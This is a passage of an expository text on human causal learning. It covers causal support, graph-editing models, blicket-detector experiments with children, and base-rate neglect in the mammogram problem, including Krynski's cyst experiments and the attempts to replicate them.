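Griffiths and Tenenbaum's own measure, causal support, compares two graphs. One has arrows into the effect from both the background and the candidate cause, and the other has an arrow from the background alone. Support is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

support = log [ P(data | graph with the arrow) / P(data | graph without it) ].

The strengths are unknown, so each of these probabilities is an average over all strengths from 0 to 1, with every value equally probable beforehand.

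Suppose the effect occurs in 4 of 8 cases with the cause and 0 of 8 without it. If the arrow exists and noisy-OR holds, the probability of these data for given strengths is

[b + s(1 − b)]^4 × [(1 − b)(1 − s)]^4 × (1 − b)^8.

The first two factors cover the cases with the cause, and the last covers the cases without it. The average over all pairs of b and s is about 0.000194. If there is no arrow, all sixteen cases depend on b alone, so the probability is b^4 × (1 − b)^12, and its average is about 0.0000323. The first average is 6.0 times the second, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.8. Someone who started with even odds should now have a credence of about 0.86 that the arrow exists.

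Now suppose the effect occurs in 8 of 8 cases with the cause and 4 of 8 without it. ΔP is still 0.5. The average without the arrow is the same as before, but the average with it is 0.000385, so the ratio is 11.9 and support is 2.5.

| Effect with cause | Effect without cause | ΔP | Power | Likelihood ratio | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99 | 4.6 |
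| 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 198 | 5.3 |

Doubling the sample at the same rates doesn't change ΔP or power, but it raises support sharply. Although power was 1 for Currie's patients, the likelihood ratio was only 2.6.

Counts of 8 of 8 against 4 of 8 are better evidence than 4 of 8 against 0 of 8, even though the best-fitting strengths make both sets of data equally probable, because the probabilities are averaged over other strengths too. With 0 of 8, even a background strength of 0.2 fits badly, since the background would have had to fail to produce the effect eight times in a row, which has a probability of 0.17. A cause of strength 0.8 fits 8 of 8 fairly well. The background alone produces the effect half the time, so the probability of eight successes is 0.43. More combinations of strengths therefore fit the 8 of 8 against 4 of 8 data, which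 makes the average higher.

Averaging over strengths also favors graphs without unnecessary arrows. Suppose the effect never occurs in eight cases with the cause or in eight without it. The graph with the arrow can fit these counts perfectly, but only if its strengths are near zero. Most of the strengths in the average would have produced the effect in some cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9 and support is −2.2.

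### What the experiments found

In 1997, Buehner and Cheng collected ratings for fifteen combinations of rates, showing participants eight cases with the cause and eight without it, one at a time. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the average ratings with each measure and found correlations of 0.97 for support, 0.89 for ΔP and 0.88 for power. ΔP can't explain why ratings changed with the background rate when ΔP stayed the same, and power can't explain why ratings differed between data sets with equal power. Neither can explain the ratings when the cause made no difference. Those ratings were highest when the effect always occurred and fell steadily as it became rarer. Support also falls, from 0.3 when the effect occurred in all eight cases in both groups to −2.2 when it occurred in none. If the effect always occurs even without the cause, the data provide almost no evidence about whether the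 cause can produce it, but if the effect never occurs, all eight cases with the cause are evidence against it.

A set of experiments by Lober and Shanks (2000) had seemed to favour ΔP. Participants read summaries of 60 or so cases, and their ratings correlated at 0.98 with ΔP and only 0.58 with power. Support did slightly better, at 0.99, mainly because of a small dip in the ratings. Three of the data sets had a ΔP of 0.4:

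- 30 of 30 with the cause, 18 of 30 without
- 24 of 30 with the cause, 12 of 30 without
- 12 of 30 with the cause, 0 of 30 without

People gave the middle case the lowest rating. ΔP is the same for all three cases and power falls steadily down the list, but support dips in the middle, because a gap between 24 and 12 could more easily arise by chance. Lober and Shanks had advised against giving the dip much weight. Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested for it with 108 Stanford students and samples of 100, and found the dip again where ΔP was 0.40 and 0.07, but not where it was 0.02.

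That experiment is stronger evidence for the dip itself than for the claim that support predicts people's ratings better than rival measures do. Support correlated with the ratings at 0.95 and ΔP at 0.94, but the ordinary chi-squared statistic, which measures association without any causal graph, had the highest correlation, at 0.97. All of these correlations were calculated after rescaling each measure to fit each set of ratings as well as possible.

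Varying the sample size distinguishes the measures more clearly. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to rank nine studies, each described on a card, by how likely the chemical was to cause the gene's expression. When half of the injected mice and none of the others showed the effect, 17 of the 20 ranked larger studies higher. When no mice in either group showed it, 16 of the 20 ranked larger studies lower. Only support predicts both rankings, because ΔP and power are constant within each set and chi-squared is constant when the effect never occurs. An earlier experiment by Peter White had found no significant effect of total sample size, but it used ratings, which let people give several studies the same number.

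Support can also be calculated when there is no comparison group. Suppose a doctor reports that one patient recovered after a new treatment, then three out of three, then twenty out of twenty, and finally that twenty untreated patients all stayed ill. Support rises from 0.4 to 0.7, 1.3 and then 23.3, while ΔP and power are undefined until the last report. Twenty people ranked these four stages and a stage with no data, and 15 of them put the stages in the same order as support does.

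Support does not always fit people's ratings best. White had proposed a simpler measure, which subtracts the cases that count against the cause from those that count for it and divides by the total. In one of his experiments, this measure correlated with ratings at 0.86, compared with 0.68 for support. Ratings also depend on the wording of the question. When experimenters ask how probable it is that a mouse whose gene is inactive would have an active gene after an injection, the answers come closer to causal power, as they should, because the question is about strength. People seem able to judge both whether an arrow exists and how strong it is, and part of the old dispute was probably over which of these judgments the participants thought they were making.

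The assumption that all strengths are equally likely can also be challenged. Lu et al. (2008) developed a Bayesian model with "generic priors", in which people expect causes to be few and strong. These priors give different values of support for the same counts, so a good fit to people's ratings is evidence for the graph comparison and the chosen priors together.

### From one arrow to a whole graph

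Causal support compares two graphs, but three variables allow 25 possible graphs without loops, four allow 543, and five allow 29,281. Computer scientists have two main ways of searching through them.

A learner can infer a causal graph by testing for independence. She checks which variables are related, and which of those relationships disappear once a third variable is known, then discards every graph that implies a different pattern. If X and Z are unrelated but each is related to Y, the only graph left is the common effect X→Y←Z. A Bayesian learner instead calculates how probable each graph makes the data, averaged over the unknown strengths of its causal links, and multiplies by the graph's prior. This gives her a credence in every graph, whereas independence tests only tell her which graphs to keep.

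Independence tests need more data than people often have. With 4 of 8 cases against 0 of 8, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A learner who relied on the test would have no grounds for drawing an arrow, although the likelihood ratio is 6 to 1 in favour of one. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people, even young children, routinely draw causal conclusions from samples too small for such tests. But people can use independence when the data are plentiful and someone else supplies the causal graphs. In a 2024 experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants chose between two proposed explanations of four variables after looking up charts of the correlations. About three fifths consistently rejected explanations that conflicted with the charts.

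Results on learning a graph from scratch vary widely. In a study by Lagnado and Sloman (2004), people watched a three-variable system for 50 trials and then did no better than chance at picking its graph from five options. In a study by Coenen and colleagues (2015), people who could switch the variables on and off picked the right graph from two options 87% of the time. Having fewer options accounts for some of the difference. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people do better when they can intervene, when they see the order of events, when the system is reliable and when each effect has few causes.

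### Keeping one graph and editing it

People probably don't update 543 credences after every observation. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, proposed that people keep a single graph and revise it one piece at a time. The name comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, unable to start again from the keel. In the model, a learner goes through three steps after seeing a new result.

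1. She adds the result to the evidence she has collected since she last changed her graph.
2. She picks a pair of variables and considers whether the arrow between them should run one way, the other way or not exist, taking the rest of her graph as correct. She tends to choose whichever option the evidence makes most probable, and may then move on to another pair.
3. After a few such choices she stops. If her graph has changed, she forgets the evidence, which now affects her beliefs only through the graph she has reached.

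The second step is close to judging causal support for one link at a time. People could therefore do well in the experiments with mice and still be unable to score whole graphs.

Bramley and colleagues tested the model on 370 people across three experiments. Participants saw three or four circles on a screen, fixed some of them on or off, watched which of the others lit up, and drew their best guess at the graph after every test. They did better than chance and worse than an ideal Bayesian learner. Their successive graphs were also much more alike than they should have been. In the four-variable problems, people changed an average of 1.7 of the six possible links between drawings, while a learner who drew each graph afresh from the correct posterior would have changed 2.9. People weren't just leaving old links in place to save effort, because the program erased the old drawing each time.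 In another of the experiments, participants also predicted the result of each test before seeing it. Their predictions matched the graph they had just drawn better than they matched an average over all graphs, as one would expect if they had only one graph in mind.

The most common mistakes involved chains. When the true graph was X→Y→Z, people often added an arrow from X to Z, because turning X on tended to turn Z on too. They could have ruled this arrow out by turning X on while holding Y off, but many never tried it. Bramley and colleagues think the order in which people consider the links matters. Someone who has already drawn X→Y and Y→Z can see that X might affect Z through Y, and that Y therefore needs to be held off. Someone who considers X and Z first has no reason to hold Y off.

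Two rival models also keep one graph at a time. In the first, people keep their current graph until a result surprises them, then draw a new one from the full posterior. In the second, the light-up rule, they add an arrow from whatever they switched on to whatever lit up, and remove the arrows to whatever stayed dark. Piecemeal editing fitted the combined data best, with the light-up rule close behind, and all three did far better than exact Bayesian updating. When each person was analysed separately, redrawing after a surprise fitted 102 people best, piecemeal editing 85, the light-up rule 80 and exact updating fewer than 30. Another 70 were best described as making small random changes that ignored the evidence, but the analysis often misclassified simulated piecemeal editors as random, so some of the 70 may have been learning. The experiments are strong evidence that most people did not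 update credences over all the graphs, but they don't show which shortcut people used.

Some researchers doubt that people keep only one graph in mind. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Samuel Gershman in which participants learned how a cue and its context related to an outcome, and seemed to weigh several structures at once, though the task had few structures to consider. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may have compared whole graphs in the three-variable problems, so the number of graphs people hold may depend on how many are possible.

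A person who holds a single graph gives it a credence of 1, and she can't revise it by conditionalization, which never lowers a credence of 1. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, address this by giving their imagined agent a set of fallback beliefs to adopt if she observes something her current beliefs rule out. In their example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and soon there are more cobras than before because people have started breeding them. His graph had no arrow from the bounty to breeding. In their theory, the fallback beliefs are simply part of the description of the agent. Piecemeal editing suggests that a person might find them by looking among the graphs that differ from her old one by an arrow or two. The governor could reach the right graph that way only if he had already thought of breeding as a variable, because rearranging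 arrows can't add a new variable.

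## Children learning which objects set off a machine

Small children often decide whether an arrow exists after seeing two or three events, whereas the adults in the last section usually saw a dozen or more cases before judging. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik took up Pearl's networks in 2000 to study how children do this. Gopnik (2021) recalls going with her graduate students every week to a computer science department reading group on Pearl's new book *Causality*.

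Gopnik and the psychologist David Sobel used a device called the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects touch it. "Blicket" is a made-up word for an object that sets it off. Blickets look no different from other blocks, and an experimenter secretly controls the box, so a child can only find out which blocks are blickets from how the box responds.

In 2001 Gopnik, Sobel and colleagues tested whether three- and four-year-olds could identify "blickets", the objects that set off a machine. Block A lit the machine alone, block B did nothing alone, and the two together lit it twice. The children called A a blicket 96% of the time and B 41% of the time. In a comparison task, A lit the machine alone three times, while B failed alone once and then worked alone twice. Each block had the same success rate in both tasks (three out of three for A, two out of three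 for B), but children called B a blicket 81.5% of the time in the comparison task, so they were doing more than counting successes. Because young children tend to say yes to questions, the experimenters made 30-month-olds choose one block. They chose A 78% of the time in the first task and about half the time in the comparison task.

A further experiment tested whether children thought that blickets make the machine go or merely associated the word with the music. Block B did nothing on the machine, and block A lit it up. While the music played, the experimenter put B back beside A and asked the child to make it stop. The children had never seen the music stop when a block came off, but 75% of them removed only A. When B had also worked by itself, half of them removed both blocks.

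### Reasoning about a block that is off the machine

In 2004 Sobel, Gopnik and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum gave children a harder inference. They placed objects A and B on the machine together twice, and it lit up both times. They then placed A on it alone to see what children would conclude about B, which was never tested by itself.

Suppose two blocks, A and B, each have a prior probability of 1/3 of being a blicket, independently of each other, and the machine lights up whenever at least one blicket is on it. Sobel (2011) sets out four hypotheses: neither block is a blicket, only A is, only B is, or both are.

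| Blickets | Prior | After A and B light it | If A alone then lights it | If A alone then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| B only | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Credence that B is a blicket** | **1/3** | **0.6** | **1/3** | **1** |

The joint trial rules out the first row. The priors of the other three rows add up to 5/9, and those of the rows where B is a blicket add up to 3/9, so the credence that B is a blicket rises to 0.6. If A then sets off the machine alone, only "A only" and "both" remain possible, and the credence returns to 1/3. If A fails, B must have set off the machine in the joint trial.

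This is explaining away in a common effect. It is complete here because a blicket always lights the machine, whereas a train failure kept the absent colleague away only 80% of the time. Once the child knows that A is a blicket, the trials with both objects give her no evidence about B, because the machine would have lit whether or not B was a blicket.

Children's answers moved in the right directions. They called B a blicket every time when A failed, and 31% of the time when A worked. Asked to make the machine go, they likewise put B on by itself more often when A had failed (84% of the time) than when it had worked (19%). About half the blocks in the warm-up had been blickets, so the children's credence that B was a blicket should have been about 0.5 after A worked. It is hard to say whether 31% is too low, since an undecided child still has to answer yes or no.

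### The associative reply

An older theory of learning has trouble explaining children's judgments about B. In 1972 Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that one event predicts another. Each cue has an associative strength. The surprise on a trial is the outcome (1 if the effect occurs, 0 if it doesn't) minus the total strength of the cues present. After the trial, the strength of each of those cues changes by a fixed share of the surprise, while the strengths of absent cues stay the same.

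If the share is one quarter, A and B each have a strength of 0.375 after two joint trials. If A then lights the machine alone, its strength rises to 0.53, and if A fails, its strength falls to 0.28. B stays at 0.375 in both cases because it wasn't on the machine. The rule doesn't have this problem when the learner first comes to expect the effect from A alone, because the joint trials then cause little surprise and B gains little strength. Psychologists call this blocking, and the version in which A's solo trial comes last is backwards blocking.

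Later associative models also adjust the strength of absent cues. Van Hamme and Wasserman's 1994 model does this by giving an absent cue a negative share of the prediction error. If B's share is minus one eighth, its strength falls to 0.30 when A works and rises to 0.42 when A fails. The direction of children's revisions therefore doesn't show whether they are using associative learning or Bayesian inference.

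Associative models have more trouble explaining the speed of the revisions. An associative model can learn from three trials if its learning rate is high enough, but it doesn't explain why the rate is high here and low in other experiments on backwards blocking, where adults needed many more trials. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues attribute the difference to prior knowledge. Someone who flips a switch and sees a light come on doesn't need a second trial to conclude that the switch controls the light, because she expects switches to work either every time or not at all. A headache that goes away after a pill is weaker evidence that the pill worked, since pills don't always work and headaches often pass by themselves. Similarly, a single success settles whether a block is a blicket, whereas one patient's recovery after a new treatment gave a causal support of only 0.4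 in the last section, where the treatment's effect could have any strength.

### Changing the share of blickets

If credence in B returns to its prior, then changing the prior should change what children say about B. The 2004 study tested this with a box of identical blocks. Some children saw 2 out of 12 blocks light the machine, and others saw 10 out of 12. Both groups then watched two new blocks from the box, A and B, light the machine together twice, after which A lit it alone. Credence in B should end at 1/6 for the first group and 5/6 for the second. Nearly all the children in both groups called A a blicket. Four-year-olds usually said that B was not a blicket when blickets were rare, and that it was when they were common. Sobel and Munro (2006), in *When Mr. Blicket Wants It, Children Are Bayesian*, note that three-year-olds did not show the same pattern.

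Neither of the associative rules above predicts this effect, because A and B appeared with the same outcomes in both groups. An associative theorist could answer that the blocks looked alike, so strength acquired by the training blocks carried over to B. Griffiths and colleagues accept that some associative model of this kind would probably fit, and leave supporters of that approach to build one no more complicated than the Bayesian model.

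Adults can give numerical ratings, which allow a more precise test of the Bayesian model. In *Bayes and blickets*, 60 students used a disguised coffee maker that supposedly detected "super lead" in pencils. Each of five groups saw a different proportion of pencils test positive (1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 5/6). The students then rated how likely two new pencils, A and B, were to contain super lead. They did this before either was tested, after the two set off the machine together, and after A set it off alone. At the end, all 60 gave A the highest possible rating, and ratings of B returned to their starting level in four of the five groups. Across all the ratings, the correlation with the model was 0.97.

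A simpler strategy would produce much the same ratings. People might use logic when the evidence shows for certain whether a pencil is super, and otherwise rely on the share of super pencils they have seen. The fifth group's answers lend this some support. When half the pencils were super, people rated B below its starting level, as if one pencil in each pair had to be ordinary. A second experiment therefore used evidence that never showed for certain whether any pencil was super. Twenty students learned that 1/6 of the pencils were super, then saw A and B set off the machine together, and then A and C. The table compares the model's credences with the students' average ratings, converted from a scale of 0 to 10.

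| | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Any pencil at the start | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| A or B after the first success | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| A after both successes | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| B or C after both successes | 0.27 | 0.34 |

B's rating falls after the second success even though B took no part in it and nobody has tested A alone. If A is super, that explains both successes, so there is less reason to think B is super. The fallback strategy can't produce this fall, because logic never identifies any pencil as super. The students' ratings moved in the right directions, and their correlation with the model is 0.98. But correlation doesn't measure how far ratings move, and these stayed too close to the middle.

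Sixteen four-year-olds who had learned that blickets were rare saw the same sequence with blocks. They called A a blicket more often than B and C taken together. They also saw a new pair, X and Y, light the machine together once, and called these blocks blickets 87% of the time. The model gives each a probability of only 0.55 of being a blicket. The children ordered the blocks correctly, but they seem to have used the rarity of blickets much less than the model does.

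### When there are more blocks

Comparing trials in which A works with trials in which A fails doesn't show why children's answers about B differ. Children may lower their credence that B is a blicket when A works, raise it when A fails, or both. Inferring that B is a blicket when A fails is easier, since nothing else can explain why the machine lit. In 2009 McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues added a better comparison, in which A and B light the machine together and then an unrelated block, C, lights it alone. If children discount B because A works, they should rate B lower after A lights the machine alone than after C does. Five- and six-year-olds did, but four-year-olds did not. Some of the four-year-olds' success in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the easier inference.

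In *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater* (2024), Benton, Kamper and colleagues extended this comparison to three blocks. If each block has a prior probability of 1/3 of being able to set off the machine, seeing the three set it off together should raise that probability to 0.47. If block A then sets it off alone, the probability for B and C should fall back to 0.33, and if A fails, it should rise to 0.6. The 63 five- and six-year-olds lowered their judgments of B and C when A worked, but did not raise them when A failed. In a second experiment, 64 children saw two of the three blocks put back on the machine together, and they did not detectably revise their judgments of the remaining block.

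Benton and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian calculation exceeds children's capacity as the number of blocks grows. Three blocks allow eight hypotheses and four allow sixteen, while an associative learner needs only one number per block. The researchers fitted a simple neural network and a Bayesian model to ten subsets of the answers. The network fitted better in seven, the Bayesian model in two, and the two tied in one.

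This is weaker support for associative learning than the score suggests. The network learned by a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, so it can't lower its estimate for an absent block, which was the one revision the children made. Much of its advantage came from the comparison trials, where children called almost every block a blicket, whether they had seen it set off the machine alone or only in a group. The network also trained on each event at least 200 times, while children saw each event once or twice. But the experiments show that adding a few blocks can make the task too hard for children. Benton and colleagues point out that they never told the children how common blickets were, and that they used a computer animation instead of the real machine. In a similar experiment in 2023, adults' answers were closer to the Bayesian ones.

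### Where the possible graphs come from

Children in these experiments start with a good deal of information. The experimenter tells them that blickets make the machine go, demonstrates with one block that works and one that doesn't, and then asks about particular blocks. Griffiths and colleagues put this into their model as three assumptions:

- Putting a block on the machine can light it, but the light doesn't cause anyone to put the block there.
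- Whether one block is a blicket is independent of whether another is.
- The machine lights if and only if at least one blicket is on it.

These assumptions rule out all but four of the 25 possible graphs before the first block touches the machine.

Laura Schulz and Gopnik left children to work out one of these matters, the direction of the arrow. Sixteen four-year-olds watched two puppets move together several times. The experimenter then visibly pulled puppet Y by its stick, and puppet X stayed still. If Y's movement caused X's, pulling Y should have moved X too, because an intervention on Y cuts only the arrows into Y. X's movement must therefore cause Y's. Children chose X as the "special" puppet, the one that made the other move, 78% of the time. When the experimenter put a rock in front of Y instead of pulling it, they chose X only 31% of the time. But the experimenter had told them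 that exactly one puppet made the other move, so they had only two graphs to choose between.

*Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people bring an abstract causal theory to each new situation and use it to generate the candidate graphs. The theory has three parts. The first, its ontology, specifies what kinds of things and properties exist, such as blocks, machines and being a blicket. The second specifies which causal relations are plausible. For example, young children in a 1982 study by Thomas Shultz expected a lamp rather than a fan to produce a spot of light. The third, functional form, specifies how causes combine and whether they always work. Bayesian inference then weighs the graphs that the theory permits.

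People need less data when their theory rules out more possibilities in advance, which would explain why they need dozens of cases to judge a chemical's effect on a gene but only a handful to identify a blicket. Griffiths and Tenenbaum acknowledge that, because people rely on their theories in this way, someone with a false theory can keep drawing false conclusions from any amount of evidence. They expect that people learn nearly all of these theories from earlier experience, and don't claim that the theories are innate.

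### Learning the theory as well

A learner can also apply Bayes' rule to her theory of how the detector works. Suppose she is unsure whether the detector is perfect or makes the wrong response to a block one time in ten. She tests six blocks three times each, and five set it off every time while one never does. These eighteen trials favor the perfect detector by more than six to one. But a single block that sets the detector off once and then fails to would rule out a perfect detector. She then uses what she has learned about the detector in her prior for every new block.

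*Bayes and blickets* tests this with 24 adults and 24 four-year-olds. Half of each group saw objects that either always or never set off the machine, and the other half also saw some that failed before working. Everyone then saw the evidence from 2001, in which A worked alone, B failed alone, and the two together worked twice. After seeing the reliable machine, adults rated B at 0.58 out of 10, and children called it a blicket 8% of the time. After seeing the faulty one, adults rated B at 3.75, and children called it a blicket 79% of the time. The children had evidently learned something general about the machine and applied it to new blocks.

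The model does not explain the children's 79%, however. With Griffiths and colleagues' settings for the faulty detector, the credence in B should be about 0.40, and almost as high, 0.36, if B fails once alone and is never placed on the machine with A. Adults' ratings were similar in these two cases, but children said yes only about 15% of the time when B had only ever failed, whether once or three times. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the task was too demanding or that yes-or-no answers concealed finer distinctions. It is also possible that children, once they knew the detector was unreliable, gave B credit for the two times the machine lit with both A and B on it.

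Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum applied the same idea to categories in 2007. Their model learns from several categories how much the members of a category tend to vary, and applies this to new ones. Suppose every box of blocks a child has opened contained either all blickets or none. If she finds one blicket in a new box, she should conclude that the rest are blickets too, whereas a child used to mixed boxes should not. A strong prior in one task can therefore come from learning in earlier ones.

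In 2011, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum went further with a learner that starts without the concept of an intervention. It has a logical language, a way to represent probabilistic dependence, a predicate with no initial meaning, and some built-in detectors for perceptual cues, such as one object launching another or an agent acting. The learner searches for general laws that explain what it observes, and these laws give the predicate the role of an intervention.

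### What updating takes for granted

Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that conditionalization only redistributes credence over a fixed set of possibilities. It doesn't add new possibilities or explain what makes any of them a thought about causes. A child can become more confident that a block makes the machine go only if she can already think of one thing as making another happen.

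Wu turns to the philosopher David Hume to explain where that thought comes from. Hume argued that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see one motion follow the other but no power that makes the second motion necessary. If we could see such a power, we could predict the second motion without ever having watched a collision. Hume argued that we don't find this power in our own will either. A person who has just become paralyzed may will her arm to move exactly as before, so she can only learn from the result whether willing works. Hume thought that after many similar cases, the mind passes by habit from the first event to the second. We feel this transition, and he believed this feeling gives us the idea that the cause makes the effect necessary.

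Wu applies this to each of the three replies. Griffiths and Tenenbaum let people learn causal theories, but their learners begin with basic assumptions about causality. The model by Kemp and colleagues learns how much features vary, but it starts with the features already specified. Goodman and colleagues' learner is the hardest case for Wu, who accepts that it acquires the role of an intervention but objects that the model takes its perceptual cues as given and doesn't explain why a causal connection feels as if it has to hold.

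The narrow claim that updating alone can't supply causal concepts is correct, because it follows from the definition of conditionalization. Bayesians can accept it, since the 2011 learner relies on a language, a search procedure and perceptual detectors as well as Bayes' rule. Wu doesn't claim that a richer Bayesian theory is impossible.

The requirement of a feeling of necessity is easier to reject. A child who takes the right block off the machine has a belief about what causes the music and can act on it, whether or not she feels that the music had to play. Wu concedes that rival accounts of causal content can make the same predictions, and that some philosophers think a concept's role in reasoning is enough to give it meaning. On that view, the 2011 model explains much of what causal thought requires, and psychologists can study the feeling separately. Some evidence also counts against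 Hume's starting point. Infants respond differently to a role swap between the objects in a launching event than to the same swap in a matched event with a delay, which suggests they perceive some causal structure directly. Wu replies that this does not show they perceive necessity.

Wu also argues that a correct credence doesn't show that a learner can use it. Two systems could report identical credences while only one uses its reports to guide its other behavior. The blicket experiments test this better than most, because researchers asked children to start and stop the machine as well as to name the blickets. But the experiments can't show where the idea of causing came from, since the three- and four-year-olds who did this already understood a request to make something go or stop.

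## The mammogram problem and neglected base rates

Four-year-olds took some account of how rare blickets were, but adults often fail to do the same when they read about a rare disease. The physician David Eddy published the standard example in 1982. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a version in which 1% of the 40-year-old women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

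By Bayes' rule, the answer is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8%. Of 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 who are healthy. The mammogram is good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of more than 8, but the odds before the test were 99 to 1 against cancer.

McNair and Feeney (2014), in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, report that most of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants answered between 70% and 90%. Doctors make the same mistake. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) reports that 79% of 160 gynecologists got a similar problem wrong. Psychologists call the error base-rate neglect, because people seem to give too little weight to the prior, here the proportion of women who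 have cancer.

At least three shortcuts lead to answers in this range. People may confuse the probability of a positive mammogram given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive mammogram, and answer 80%. They may subtract 9.6 from 80 and get about 70%, or subtract it from 100 and get about 90%, which would be right if 9.6% of positive results were false.

### A number with no place in the model

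In 2007 Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people go wrong because they reason about causes and one of the numbers doesn't fit. Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, a doctoral thesis, had already set out the idea and the experiments. On this account, a reader goes through three steps:

1. She builds a causal model from what she already knows. Here it has one arrow, from cancer to a positive mammogram.
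2. She attaches the numbers in the problem to the model. The 1% is the prior for cancer, and the 80% is the strength of the arrow.
3. She infers the answer from the completed model.

She gets stuck at the second step. The 9.6% is the rate of positive mammograms among women without cancer, but in her model only cancer can cause a positive mammogram. She can tell that the number matters, so she guesses at a formula, such as subtracting it from 80%. If this explanation is right, she should do better when the problem includes a cause for the false positives, such as benign cysts. Her model would then have two causes with a common effect, cancer→positive mammogram←cyst, and she could assign every number to a part of it.

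People could treat the 9.6% as the strength of a background cause, like the one in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model of judgments from counts, so it isn't obvious that they lack a place for it. Krynski has to assume that people think a positive mammogram never happens without a specific cause. The thesis suggests that people find it easier to think about causes that may or may not be present than about mechanisms that fail at random.

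### The two cyst experiments

Krynski's first experiment had 157 participants, about half of them MIT students and the rest passengers waiting in line at an airport. Everyone read that 2% of the women at a screening have cancer and that most women with cancer test positive. One group then read that there is a "6% chance that a woman without cancer will receive a positive mammogram". The other group read that roughly 6% of the women who don't have cancer have a harmless cyst instead, which is dense enough to be mistaken for a tumor on the X-ray and so produces a positive result. The right answer is about 25% in both versions, and Krynski counted any answer from 20% to 25% as correct.

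The second experiment tested 59 MIT undergraduates on a harder problem, with a prevalence of 1% and an 80% chance of detecting cancer. The standard version read, "Of those without breast cancer, 15% received a positive result". In the cyst version, 30% of the women had a benign cyst, and 50% of those with a cyst tested positive. This version didn't describe how cysts affect the X-ray, in case that vivid description had helped people in the first experiment. The right answer is about 5.1%, and only exact answers counted.

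| | Correct | Base-rate neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no cause given | 16 of 76 (21%) | 19 of 76 (25%) |
| Experiment 1, cysts | 31 of 79 (39%) | 3 of 79 (4%) |
| Experiment 2, no cause given | 4 of 29 (14%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Experiment 2, cysts | 11 of 30 (37%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

McNair and Feeney give somewhat higher rates of correct answers for the 2007 article. In both experiments, roughly 45% of people answered correctly when the problem mentioned cysts, compared with 25% and 15% when it didn't. In both accounts, most people still got the answer wrong, but very few of those who read about cysts gave the high answers typical of base-rate neglect.

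Most of the high answers in the first experiment were 94%, which is 100% minus the 6% false-positive rate. The people who gave this answer mistook the false-positive rate for the proportion of positive results that are wrong. "Base-rate neglect" is a slightly misleading name for this mistake, because it begins with misreading the false-positive rate, not the base rate. The mistake also fits Krynski's account, since these people had trouble with the false-positive rate, which he says has no place in the model.

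A third experiment, with 60 MIT students, addressed two other explanations. In the first experiment, the sentences about cancer and cysts had begun the same way, which might have prompted people to compare the two numbers. People might also have found the false-positive rate hard to believe and ignored it. Krynski removed the parallel phrasing and asked everyone how accurate the statistics seemed. The cyst version again produced more correct answers, even though people rated its figures as slightly less believable.

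### Later attempts to repeat the result

McNair and Feeney, at Queen's University Belfast, noticed that the cyst version in the second experiment contains four numbers, while the standard version contains three. The extra number, rather than the cause, might have improved people's answers. They therefore wrote problems in which both versions had the same numbers and only one gave a cause for the false positives.

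In their first experiment, 64 people solved eight such problems while remembering a pattern of dots, a task meant to show whether building a causal model takes effort. Naming a cause halved base-rate neglect but did not increase the number of correct answers. In a follow-up with 40 people, naming a cause again made little difference to accuracy, with 25% of answers correct when a cause was named and 22% when it was not.

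In the second experiment, McNair and Feeney dropped the memory task and gave 100 people four problems each. Among those who had to work out a number, naming a cause raised the rate of correct answers from 11% to 24%, counting any answer within 5% of the right one as correct. When they counted only exact answers, as Krynski had in the 5.1% problem, the rates fell to 2% and 4%, and the difference was no longer significant.

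Their third experiment, with 126 people, included a direct repeat of Krynski's second experiment. Hardly anyone gave the exact answer, and the cyst version did not significantly improve results. On three further problems, with the looser scoring, about 22% of answers were correct in the four-number version, 21% when the problem named a cause but kept the original three numbers, and 10% when it named no cause. Any benefit therefore seems to come from naming a cause rather than from the extra number, but it is much smaller than the original experiments suggested.

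McNair and Feeney suspect that the populations differ, since students at top universities tend to do better on such problems. In two later experiments, naming a cause helped only participants with good numerical skills. However, Krynski found no significant difference between MIT students and airport passengers in the first experiment. That problem was easier because anyone who realized they had to compare 2% and 6% was nearly finished. Numerical skills may matter more when the problem also requires several multiplications.

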